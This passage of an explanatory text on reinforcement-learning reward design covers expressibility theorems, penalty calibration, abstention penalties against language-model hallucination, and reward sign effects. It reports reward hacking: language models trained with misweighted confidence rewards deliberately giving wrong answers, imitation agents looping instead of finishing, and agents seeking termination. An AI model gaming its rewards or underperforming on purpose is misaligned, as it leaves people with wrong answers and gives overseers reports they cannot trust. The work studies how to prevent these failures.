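K₀ + H₁ > K₀ + H₀, so H₁ > H₀

These contradict each other for any choice of rewards and discount factor, because whether singing in the hall is good depends on what the robot does in the kitchen, and a Markov reward for the hall can't depend on that. For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express the goal that a robot on a grid keep moving in one direction, when any direction is acceptable.

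The owner could avoid the problem by picking one of the acceptable policies, say singing only in the kitchen. A reward of 1 for singing in the kitchen and for silence in the hall, and 0 otherwise, would express that policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function. But a designer who already knows the right action in every state has little need for a learning agent.

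If Alice's environment is finite and she knows it completely, she can check whether any reward function expresses her goal. An algorithm by Abel and colleagues computes how often each relevant policy visits each state, discounting later visits. It then writes her requirements as linear inequalities in the unknown rewards and solves them. Any solution is a suitable reward function, and if there is no solution, no suitable reward function exists. In experiments on small random environments, nearly every setting tested had some inexpressible goals, and there were more of them when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues also proved that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

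### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals Markov rewards can express. They describe a goal by a person's preferences between gambles over sequences of events. Four of their conditions on these preferences are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which yield the utilities in the previous section.

Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable fails this condition. Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires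 that if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is about time. Take two courses of events, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where u is the person's utility and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step t. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures or remove it, but can't reverse it. When γ(t) = 1, a person facing an even chance of A or B doesn't care which of the two the extra step delays.

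Rewards follow almost at once. Let B be the course in which nothing happens and give it a utility of zero. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

which is the rule for a return, with u(t) as the reward for the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function and a discount for each step can express a person's preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The rewards are then fixed up to a positive rescaling. We can't also add a constant to them, because doing nothing has to stay at zero.

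The singing robot violates the fifth axiom because an earlier step determines which of two futures is better. Singing in the hall is better than silence if the robot kept quiet in the kitchen, but worse if it sang there.

A reward can still express preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms. The designer can set the reward for each step to the change it makes in the utility of the history so far, and these changes add up to the right total. But computing this reward may require remembering the whole history.

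*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) weakens the fifth condition to require only that preferences between futures not depend on the past. Each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes after it. The multiplier can exceed 1, unlike a discount factor.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

These axioms are hard to apply to a goal stated in ordinary words. Skalse and Abate instead examine three common kinds of goal and ask when a Markov reward function can rank all policies in the same order as the goal. They prefer this to the easier test of matching only the best policy, because training may not reach the best policy.

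The first kind combines several objectives, each with its own reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can express such a goal only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Suppose a robot serves two flats and the designer wants the worse-served flat to get as many parcels as possible. One policy brings ten parcels to the first flat and none to the second, another does the reverse, a third brings four to each, and a fourth parks. The designer ranks the third policy highest. With weights w₁ and w₂, that requires

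4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₁, 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₂, and 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is true only if w₁ + w₂ is negative. The last inequality requires it to be positive, so no weights work. Except in special cases, a weighted sum also can't express strict priorities, such as ranking policies by safety first and using speed only to break ties.

Risk-averse goals are hard to express for a different reason. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays more on average. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the money increases. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't transform the return in this way when γ is at least 0.5. No new rewards will have a total that is, say, the logarithm of the old total, because if two reward functions put every conceivable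 course of events in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The designer can still raise the penalty for a broken vase, which makes the robot more careful with vases but not averse to variation in its total reward.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the goal is the average minus λ times the variance, the second plan is better whenever λ is above 2. To follow that plan, the agent has to know which reward it received first.

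Skalse and Abate call the third kind of goal modal, because it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is "Always be able to return to the start." The robot must not pass through a door that locks behind it, though it need not return. In any one house, the designer can list the states from which the robot cannot return and penalise them. That list will be wrong in another house, and no single reward function expresses such a goal in every environment. This limitation matters because modal goals can help when the real environment is more dangerous than the simulation, or when the reward function leaves out something the owner cares about.

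### Memory, constraints and several rewards

Often the simplest remedy is to add the missing information to the state. Suppose the singing robot alternates between the rooms, and its state includes what it did in the previous room. The owner can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does something different from last time, and the best policy is to sing in one room and keep quiet in the other.

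For a task with several stages, a reward machine tracks which stage the agent has reached and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that mines ore and takes it to a market. The agent earns 1 if it has collected gold, 1.1 if it has collected platinum, and nothing if it does things in the wrong order or steps on a trap. The reward at the market depends on what the agent did earlier, but standard algorithms can handle this once the stage is part of the state. The paper extends reward machines, which previously gave only fixed rewards, to rewards that vary by chance.

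For goals about the total, the agent can carry a running account of it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number they call the stock to the state and update it after each step:

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, which the agent discounts from the present. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent can see from the stock whether it randomly received 0 or 1. The method can handle several forms of risk aversion, limits on the total, and goals such as keeping the total close to a target. The researchers trained one agent to play the video game Pong and could give it different scores to aim for. The agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns. The researchers show that ordinary methods based on averages fail for some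 of these goals, even when the state includes the stock.

When the goal includes a hard limit, the designer can state the limit separately and have the agent maximise a reward subject to it. Suppose the owner allows at most a 10% chance of breaking the vase. A safe route is worth 5 with no risk, and a fast route is worth 8 with a 20% risk, so the owner prefers the safe one. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot sets out or stays parked, which is worth 0 and carries no risk. The fast route's overall risk falls to 10%, which the owner allows, and its average value is 4, compared with 2.5 for the safe route. The owner now prefers the fast route, and this switch violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their theorem doesn't cover such goals. Whether that counts against the goal or the axiom depends on why the owner set the limit. If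 the limit is a rough guide to caution, a penalty may replace it, but if it comes from an insurance contract, the owner has to keep to it.

Designers can also keep several reward functions and train the agent on a rule for combining them. Specialised algorithms exist for rules that set strict priorities or limits. Skalse and Abate suggest that a more general method could handle any combination that changes smoothly with the separate returns. Designers still have to choose the rule, which can be as hard as choosing weights.

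### Whether a single number is enough

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues, goes further than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. This claim is about what agents will learn, so even if it is true, it doesn't guarantee that a designer can express a particular goal as a reward.

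The best argument that a single number can express any goal is that the five axioms look like minimum standards for a coherent goal. An autonomous taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Every route it takes implies some trade-off among them, so the designer may as well choose that trade-off openly. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, Bowling and colleagues' theorem guarantees that suitable rewards exist. A person can state a coherent goal and still pursue it badly, so evidence that people often choose irrationally doesn't refute this argument. Markov rewards are also practical because, as Abel and Ho point out, they fit easily into many existing planning and learning algorithms.

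Critics reply that some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field. A person may have no view on how to trade justice against mercy, but the completeness axiom would require one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) looks at animals, which have several drives at once, such as hunger and thirst. It concedes that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, but argues that the form of some drives is still a problem. It treats an animal's instrumental goals as minimum criteria, so more of the same need not be better once the minimum is met.

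The critics are right about Markov rewards over a fixed state, as the singing robot example shows, but many of their examples stop being problems once the state includes the right memory. The harder cases are limits on risk, strict priorities and values that a person can't compare, because the designer may not accept any exchange rate between the objectives. A reward function can express an exchange rate such as "a broken vase is as bad as 20 extra steps." If the goal is a limit, such as "at most one run in ten may break the vase," the designer can use a training method that handles constraints, or replace the limit with a penalty and accept that the robot's caution will depend on the size of that penalty.

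## Setting the sizes of rewards and penalties

So far the delivery robot has lost 20 points for breaking a vase, without any reason for choosing that number. To judge a penalty, we can work out which trades it implies. With a penalty of B, the short route is worth 10 − 2 − 0.1B = 8 − 0.1B, and the long route is worth 5. The short route is better if

8 − 0.1B > 5, so B < 30

When B = 30, the routes are equally good. The long route takes three extra steps and avoids a 10% risk of breaking the vase, so three steps of delay are as bad as that risk, and 30 steps are as bad as breaking the vase.

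In a house where the short route has only a 1% risk, the routes tie at B = 300. But in every house, each step carries a penalty of 1, so a penalty of B makes one broken vase as bad as B steps of delay. A designer can therefore choose B by asking how long the owner would wait to save a vase. If a step takes ten seconds, B = 30 makes a broken vase as bad as getting the parcel five minutes later. An owner who would wait up to an hour needs B = 360.

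Raising B also changes how the vase compares with the parcel:

| Trade | B = 20 | B = 360 |
|---|---|---|
| One broken vase, in delay | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1 hour |
| One broken vase, in deliveries | 2 | 36 |
| One delivery, in delay | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

Suppose a house has only the short route. With B = 360, that route is worth 8 − 36 = −28, so the robot should park. If the owner would still want the parcel at a 10% risk to the vase, the reward for delivery has to rise from 10 to more than 38.

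Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which removes the need for separate weights. If the owner would pay 5 cents to save a step and $90 to save the vase, then B = 90/0.05 = 1,800. Governments price small risks of death this way. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 was worth $116. Some outcomes are harder to convert. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, which have no obvious exchange rate.

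### The standard gamble

A designer can also find B by asking the owner about risk, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard gamble. Once the owner considers a lottery exactly as good as a sure outcome, the designer sets the rewards so that the two have equal expected returns.

For the robot, the sure outcome is a delivery in five steps with no damage, which is worth 5. The lottery is a delivery in two steps with a chance q of breaking the vase, which is worth 8 − qB. If the owner is indifferent at some q, then

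5 = 8 − qB, so B = 3/q

B should be 30 for an owner who is indifferent at a 10% risk, 300 at 1%, and 3,000 at 0.1%. An owner who can't tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1% leaves B uncertain by a factor of ten, so it helps to ask about delay as well. If the owner would wait an hour to save the vase (B = 360) and is indifferent at a 1% risk (B = 300), the two answers roughly agree. If the owner is instead indifferent at 10% (B = 30), they conflict, and the owner needs to reconsider one of them.

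The standard gamble can also show that a reward has the wrong shape. A natural reward for a self-driving taxi is the fraction of the route it covers, so that a full trip earns 1. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn 0.5 on average, but the researchers would much rather use the second, which means they value a ride to the halfway point less than a 50% chance of a full trip. If a passenger would accept as little as a 10% chance of a full trip instead, then stopping halfway should earn 0.1.

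### How many crashes a reward function allows

The calculation also works in reverse. Given a finished reward function, we can solve for the odds at which a gamble and a sure outcome are equally good under it. Knox and colleagues did this with published reward functions for self-driving cars, as one of eight checks they propose.

They compare three courses of events. The car can stay parked, complete its trip, or drive well until it crashes halfway. Staying parked is the sure outcome, because the car can always do it. If G is the return and p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the indifference point is the p that solves

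G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At any higher p, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. To make p easier to interpret, they convert it to a distance. For each crash, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

In their illustration, a crash has a return of −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability of success, p, satisfies −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p). This gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If trips are 1 km long and crashes happen halfway on average, the car drives 0.25/0.75 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash. These rewards therefore favour driving over staying parked even for a car that crashes once every kilometre.

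Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely and could do the calculation for nine. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked, so there is no indifference point, and the car gets a higher return by setting off even if it is certain to crash. One of the seven concerned a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

The reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and takes away 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a 1 km trip returns 1,003, a crash halfway returns 501 and staying parked returns 0. Another paper has a collision penalty of 10, but at the best speed the car earns about 4.9 every tenth of a second, so the penalty cancels about 0.2 seconds of driving. A car that crashes also loses the rest of the trip's reward, so it has a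 reason to avoid crashes once it is moving, but no risk of a crash is high enough to make staying parked better.

The other two reward functions do have indifference points:

| Task | Parked | Success | Crash | p | Km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −31.42 | −2,342 | 0.9617 | 1.02 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 0.8349 | 0.11 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but the paper's reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value leads to their p.)

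Knox and colleagues based their human benchmark on estimates of police-reported crashes among US drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 go the furthest between crashes, and those aged 16 and 17 go the shortest distance. To represent a drunk teenager, they multiplied the teenage crash rate by 37. American law lets sober teenagers drive and forbids drunk driving, so the risk society accepts should lie somewhere between that of a sober teenager and that of a drunk one. Even the stricter of the two reward functions in the table would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

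The comparison is rough because the two tasks cover only about 40 and 20 metres, in places where crashes are especially likely, and Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and distances. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But these problems would have to distort the result by a factor of 2,000 for even the stricter reward function to match the drunk teenager.

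A factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per crash. In the illustration, the return from a crash would have to fall from −10 to about −30,000 to require even that level of safety.

Such a large penalty can make learning difficult. Early in training, the car drives badly, so it may correctly learn that parking is its best option and never get the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this but argue against solving it with a lenient penalty, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives, while the task stays the same. Designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well. They can also define the task with the true penalty but train with a smaller one at first, raising it to full size as the car improves.

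### When a language model should answer

A language model that faces a question also chooses between a gamble and a sure outcome. It can answer, and be right or wrong, or it can abstain by saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

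Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is the indifference point. It equals m from earlier, the value of the middle reward after we rescale the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1.

| Penalty λ | Answer only if p is above | Expected score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
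| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A designer who knows the threshold t can set the penalty to λ = t/(1 − t). With a penalty of 9, for example, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so the model should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

Other scores produce the same threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, mostly give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use 1 − t, 0 and −t. For t = 0.75, the scores above are 1, 0 and −3, the first paper's are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the second paper's are 0.25, 0 and −0.75. The three sets differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift. The shift doesn't change the best policy here because every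 question receives exactly one score.

### The case against grading only for accuracy

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing and helps explain why models still make plausible false statements, known as hallucinations. They prove that the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right one time in 365, so its expected score is 1/365. With a penalty of λ = 1 for wrong answers, it would be about −0.99.

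"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use scores on such tests to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

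Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to the main tests and stating the penalty in each question. Some human exams already do this, including India's JEE, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues' text pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, the value used in the 2026 paper. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't solve the problem without a change in grading, because searches sometimes fail and some questions have no available answer, and in those cases the grading still favours a guess. Researchers have also built separate tests for hallucination, but a model that does well on those by abstaining more will lose points on the far more numerous tests of accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore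 calls for changes to the main scoreboards.

Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so no single λ suits every question. Stating the penalty partly solves this, because a model can then adjust to any value and testers don't need to agree on one. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a real question. A test with stated penalties can show whether a model adjusts to the stakes it is given, but not whether it can judge the stakes for itself.

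The three categories are also crude. A small slip and a dangerous falsehood both count as wrong, and a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn" doesn't fit neatly into any category. Kalai and colleagues agree, but point out that the three categories at least include "I don't know", unlike grading with only right and wrong.

The 2026 paper tested whether stated penalties would make a safer method more attractive to developers. In this method, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. When the questions stated rules equivalent to λ = 1, the method raised all four scores, with Grok 4 going from 0.22 to 0.26.

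The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. At λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored below zero without the safer method, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

### What training with penalties has achieved

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in training. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward functions. The first gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention, so the model should always guess. The second gives 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same question, and only the second reward scores an abstention higher than a wrong answer. With that reward, abstention became more common in groups where it was the best response and less common in groups that included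 a right answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds that it controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Training one model to follow whatever penalty it is given has proved harder. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose a random threshold t for each training question, told the model the penalty t/(1 − t), and applied it. The small model, with 4 billion parameters, did not learn to change how often it abstained as the threshold changed. It abstained too much even at t = 0, where it should always guess, and was often less accurate than a model trained with the ordinary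 reward. Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. Another possible cause is that some training algorithms rescale rewards and so lose the penalty's size.

They had more success when the model stated a confidence c with each answer and a simple rule replaced the answer with an abstention whenever c was below t. This let them average the reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. They first rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. For thresholds below c, the system answers, which contributes c to the average if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. For thresholds above c, it abstains, which contributes c − c². The totals are

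right answer: 2c − c²

wrong answer: −c²

If the model states confidence c in an answer whose true probability of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which equals p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. Since the highest value is p², it also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. They counted a response as good if the model answered correctly, or if it abstained when its answer would have been wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, 78% of responses were good, compared with 39% after ordinary training. The model's accuracy without abstention was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% from ordinary training. If it had abstained on every problem, 60.5% of its responses would have counted as good, so it had learned to some extent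 which of its answers to trust.

The result on SimpleQA, which the model had not trained on, is less impressive. The share of good responses rose from 14% before training to 54%. But the trained model could answer only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so abstaining every time would have scored 94%.

Rewards for stated confidence can also go wrong if their parts have the wrong sizes. The reward above equals 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Suppose a designer multiplies the squared error by k to make accurate confidence more important. A model that answers as well as it can and states its true confidence then has an expected reward of

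p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 2 and p = 0.3, this is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. The model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence near 0, which earns almost 0. This is the better choice whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, so with k = 2 the model should replace any answer it thinks is less than 50% likely to be right with a wrong one. If k is at most 1, it never gains by doing this.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that models trained with badly designed rewards of this kind do learn to answer some questions wrongly. They also prove that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over different thresholds, as Wu and colleagues did, doesn't create this incentive.

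Developers can train a separate component to decide which answers to show, instead of training the model that answers. Terven and colleagues tried both approaches with a 14-billion-parameter model. Twelve reinforcement learning runs, covering four training variants, gave no consistent improvement, though each run used only 504 questions. The researchers then left the model unchanged and trained a selector to estimate the probability that each of the model's answers was right. The system showed an answer only if this estimate was above the threshold.

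On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence let through answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set, NQ-Open, the selector still did better than the filter but scored below 0, so abstaining from every question would have been better. Terven and colleagues fitted the selector's probabilities to TriviaQA and used them unchanged on NQ-Open. Even a well-chosen penalty leads to good decisions only if the system's estimate of p is accurate for the questions it is given.

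## Where to put zero when an episode can end early

Adding 1 to the reward for every step made the long route the delivery robot's best option, because that route takes more steps. If we add k instead, the short route gains 2k and the long route gains 5k. Parking gains nothing, because it ends the episode at once and everything after the end counts as zero. With B = 20, the expected returns are:

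| Option | Expected return | k = −4 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 + 2k | −2 | 6 | 8 |
| Long route | 5 + 5k | −15 | 5 | 10 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option | | Park | Short route | Long route |

The long route beats the short one when 5 + 5k > 6 + 2k, which means k > 1/3. Parking beats the short route when 6 + 2k < 0, which means k < −3. The short route is best only when k is between those two values.

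The shift changes the penalty for each step from 1 to 1 − k. At k = 1/3 the penalty is 2/3, so breaking the vase, which loses 20 points, is as bad as 30 steps of delay. The routes tied at this same ratio when the step penalty was 1 and B was 30. At k = 1 delay has no penalty, so no amount of time saved can justify a risk to the vase.

When k is above 1, the robot earns points just for walking. Suppose k = 2, γ = 0.99 and the robot can also pace up and down at the junction. Pacing forever earns 1 per step and is worth 100, while the long route is worth about 14.5, so the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar grid world, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If that reward is changed to any positive number, the best policy is to avoid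 the goal.

### The reward for having stopped

We can make the shift harmless again by continuing to give k after the episode ends. Suppose the robot receives k at every step until ten steps have passed since it reached the junction, whether or not its episode is over. Every option then gains 10k, so the returns become 6 + 10k, 5 + 10k and 10k, and the short route is best for any k. In a discounted task, the robot can instead keep receiving k forever, and every option gains k/(1 − γ), as in a task that never ends.

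The end of an episode is usually represented as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every step earns zero by convention. Adding a constant to all the rewards before the end, but not to the zero in the absorbing state, shifts only part of the reward function. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't cause this problem, because the zero stays zero.

In an endless task with only two reward values, the choice of the two numbers doesn't affect the best policy. But if the agent can end the episode, the zero for ending is a third value, so the choice matters. Rewards of 2 for good states and 1 for all others make ending the worst outcome. With 0 and −1, ending is as good as staying in a good state. With −1 and −2, ending is better than anything else the agent can do.

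### Agents that seek or avoid death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out what this means for AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learning agent, and for some related agents. The probabilities such an agent assigns to what it will observe after each action can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. They prove that defining death this way gives each policy the same value it would have in an environment where death leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

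Two of their theorems concern an agent that knows its environment exactly. If no reward is negative, as when rewards lie between 0 and 1, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Death is worth 0, and the theorem assumes that some available action has a value other than 0, which in this case must be positive. Now suppose the designer shifts the rewards to lie between −1 and 0. An agent that used to earn 0.6 per step earns −0.4, while death is still worth 0. If every reward is below zero, every way of staying alive is worth less than dying, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as it has one. (An agent that could earn exactly 0 forever would be indifferent, so the proof requires strictly negative rewards.)

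These theorems cover only certain death, so they don't imply that an agent with positive rewards will be careful. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can safely earn 0.1 per step forever, for a total discounted reward of 1. It can instead take a gamble with an even chance of dying immediately or earning 1 per step forever. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent should take it.

An agent that has to learn about its environment behaves less predictably. AIXI only sees histories in which it has survived, so each danger it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of dying on the course it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped. But where it no longer expects to die, the value of death has little effect on what it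 does.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An AI system designed this way would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that such a system would itself be a hazard, and that the agents in their theorems are incomputable, so real ones may behave differently. The goal a system learns may also differ from its reward, as happened in CoinRun. A network trained on negative rewards may learn to end episodes quickly in its simulator without learning anything about being switched off.

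*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) describes a physical robot that nonetheless learned to end its episodes as fast as it could. The robot had five actuators, hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. An episode ended in failure when any motor drew more than 1 ampere, and every reward before that was negative. With the usual value of zero after the end, training converged on overloading the motors.

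Kobayashi also tested shifts in simulation, on a task that involves balancing a double pendulum. One standard type of algorithm had an average return of 8,662 with the original positive rewards, but only 36, measured on the original scale, after Kobayashi subtracted 10 from the reward for each step. Since a step earns at most 10 on that scale, a pendulum that fell over within a few steps would earn about this much. Kobayashi writes that such offsets leave the optimal policy unchanged, but that is true only if the value of ending shifts too.

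Kobayashi's remedy is to deliberately underestimate the value of ending an episode. Of three treatments, each tried three times, this was the only one with which the robot learned to swing properly. It suits tasks in which ending means failure. When ending means success, a low value makes the agent keep looking for something better, which Kobayashi considers the less harmful mistake.

### Rewards learned from an expert

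Some developers never choose the sign of the rewards directly. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns more for steps that resemble the expert's. Let D be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a step came from the expert. Three common formulas turn D into a reward:

| Reward | Sign | Value at D = 0.5 |
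|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 |

All three increase with D, so they rank any two steps in the same order. They differ in how a step compares with ending the episode.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can reward an agent more for departing from the expert's behavior than for imitating it. In the paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. An ideal discriminator gives the step back a D of 0, because the expert never takes it, the step from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, and the step to the goal a D of 2/3. Under the positive formula, these steps earn 0, 0.69 and 1.10. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and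 the path with the detour 2.44.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias and work out when it occurs in a simplified case. Suppose every expert action earns R, every other action earns 0, and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and an expert action that doesn't finish the task earns

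γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is almost 50 times as much.

Negative rewards lead to the opposite problem, termination bias, in which the agent ends the episode as quickly as it can. This helps if completing the task is the only way to end the episode, but it can hurt if there are other ways.

Jena and colleagues compared the formulas on five grid tasks. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success, and in DistShift the agent can step into lava. The success rates were:

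| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Constant, negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |

With positive rewards, the agents kept going until the time limit in every task. The last row is a control with an untrained discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so the agent lost 0.69 per step whatever it did. The agent still solved Empty every time, without any information from the expert.

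Kostrikov and colleagues found the same effect with a positive constant in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. An agent that earned the same reward for every step reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect the sign of the reward more than anything the discriminator has learned.

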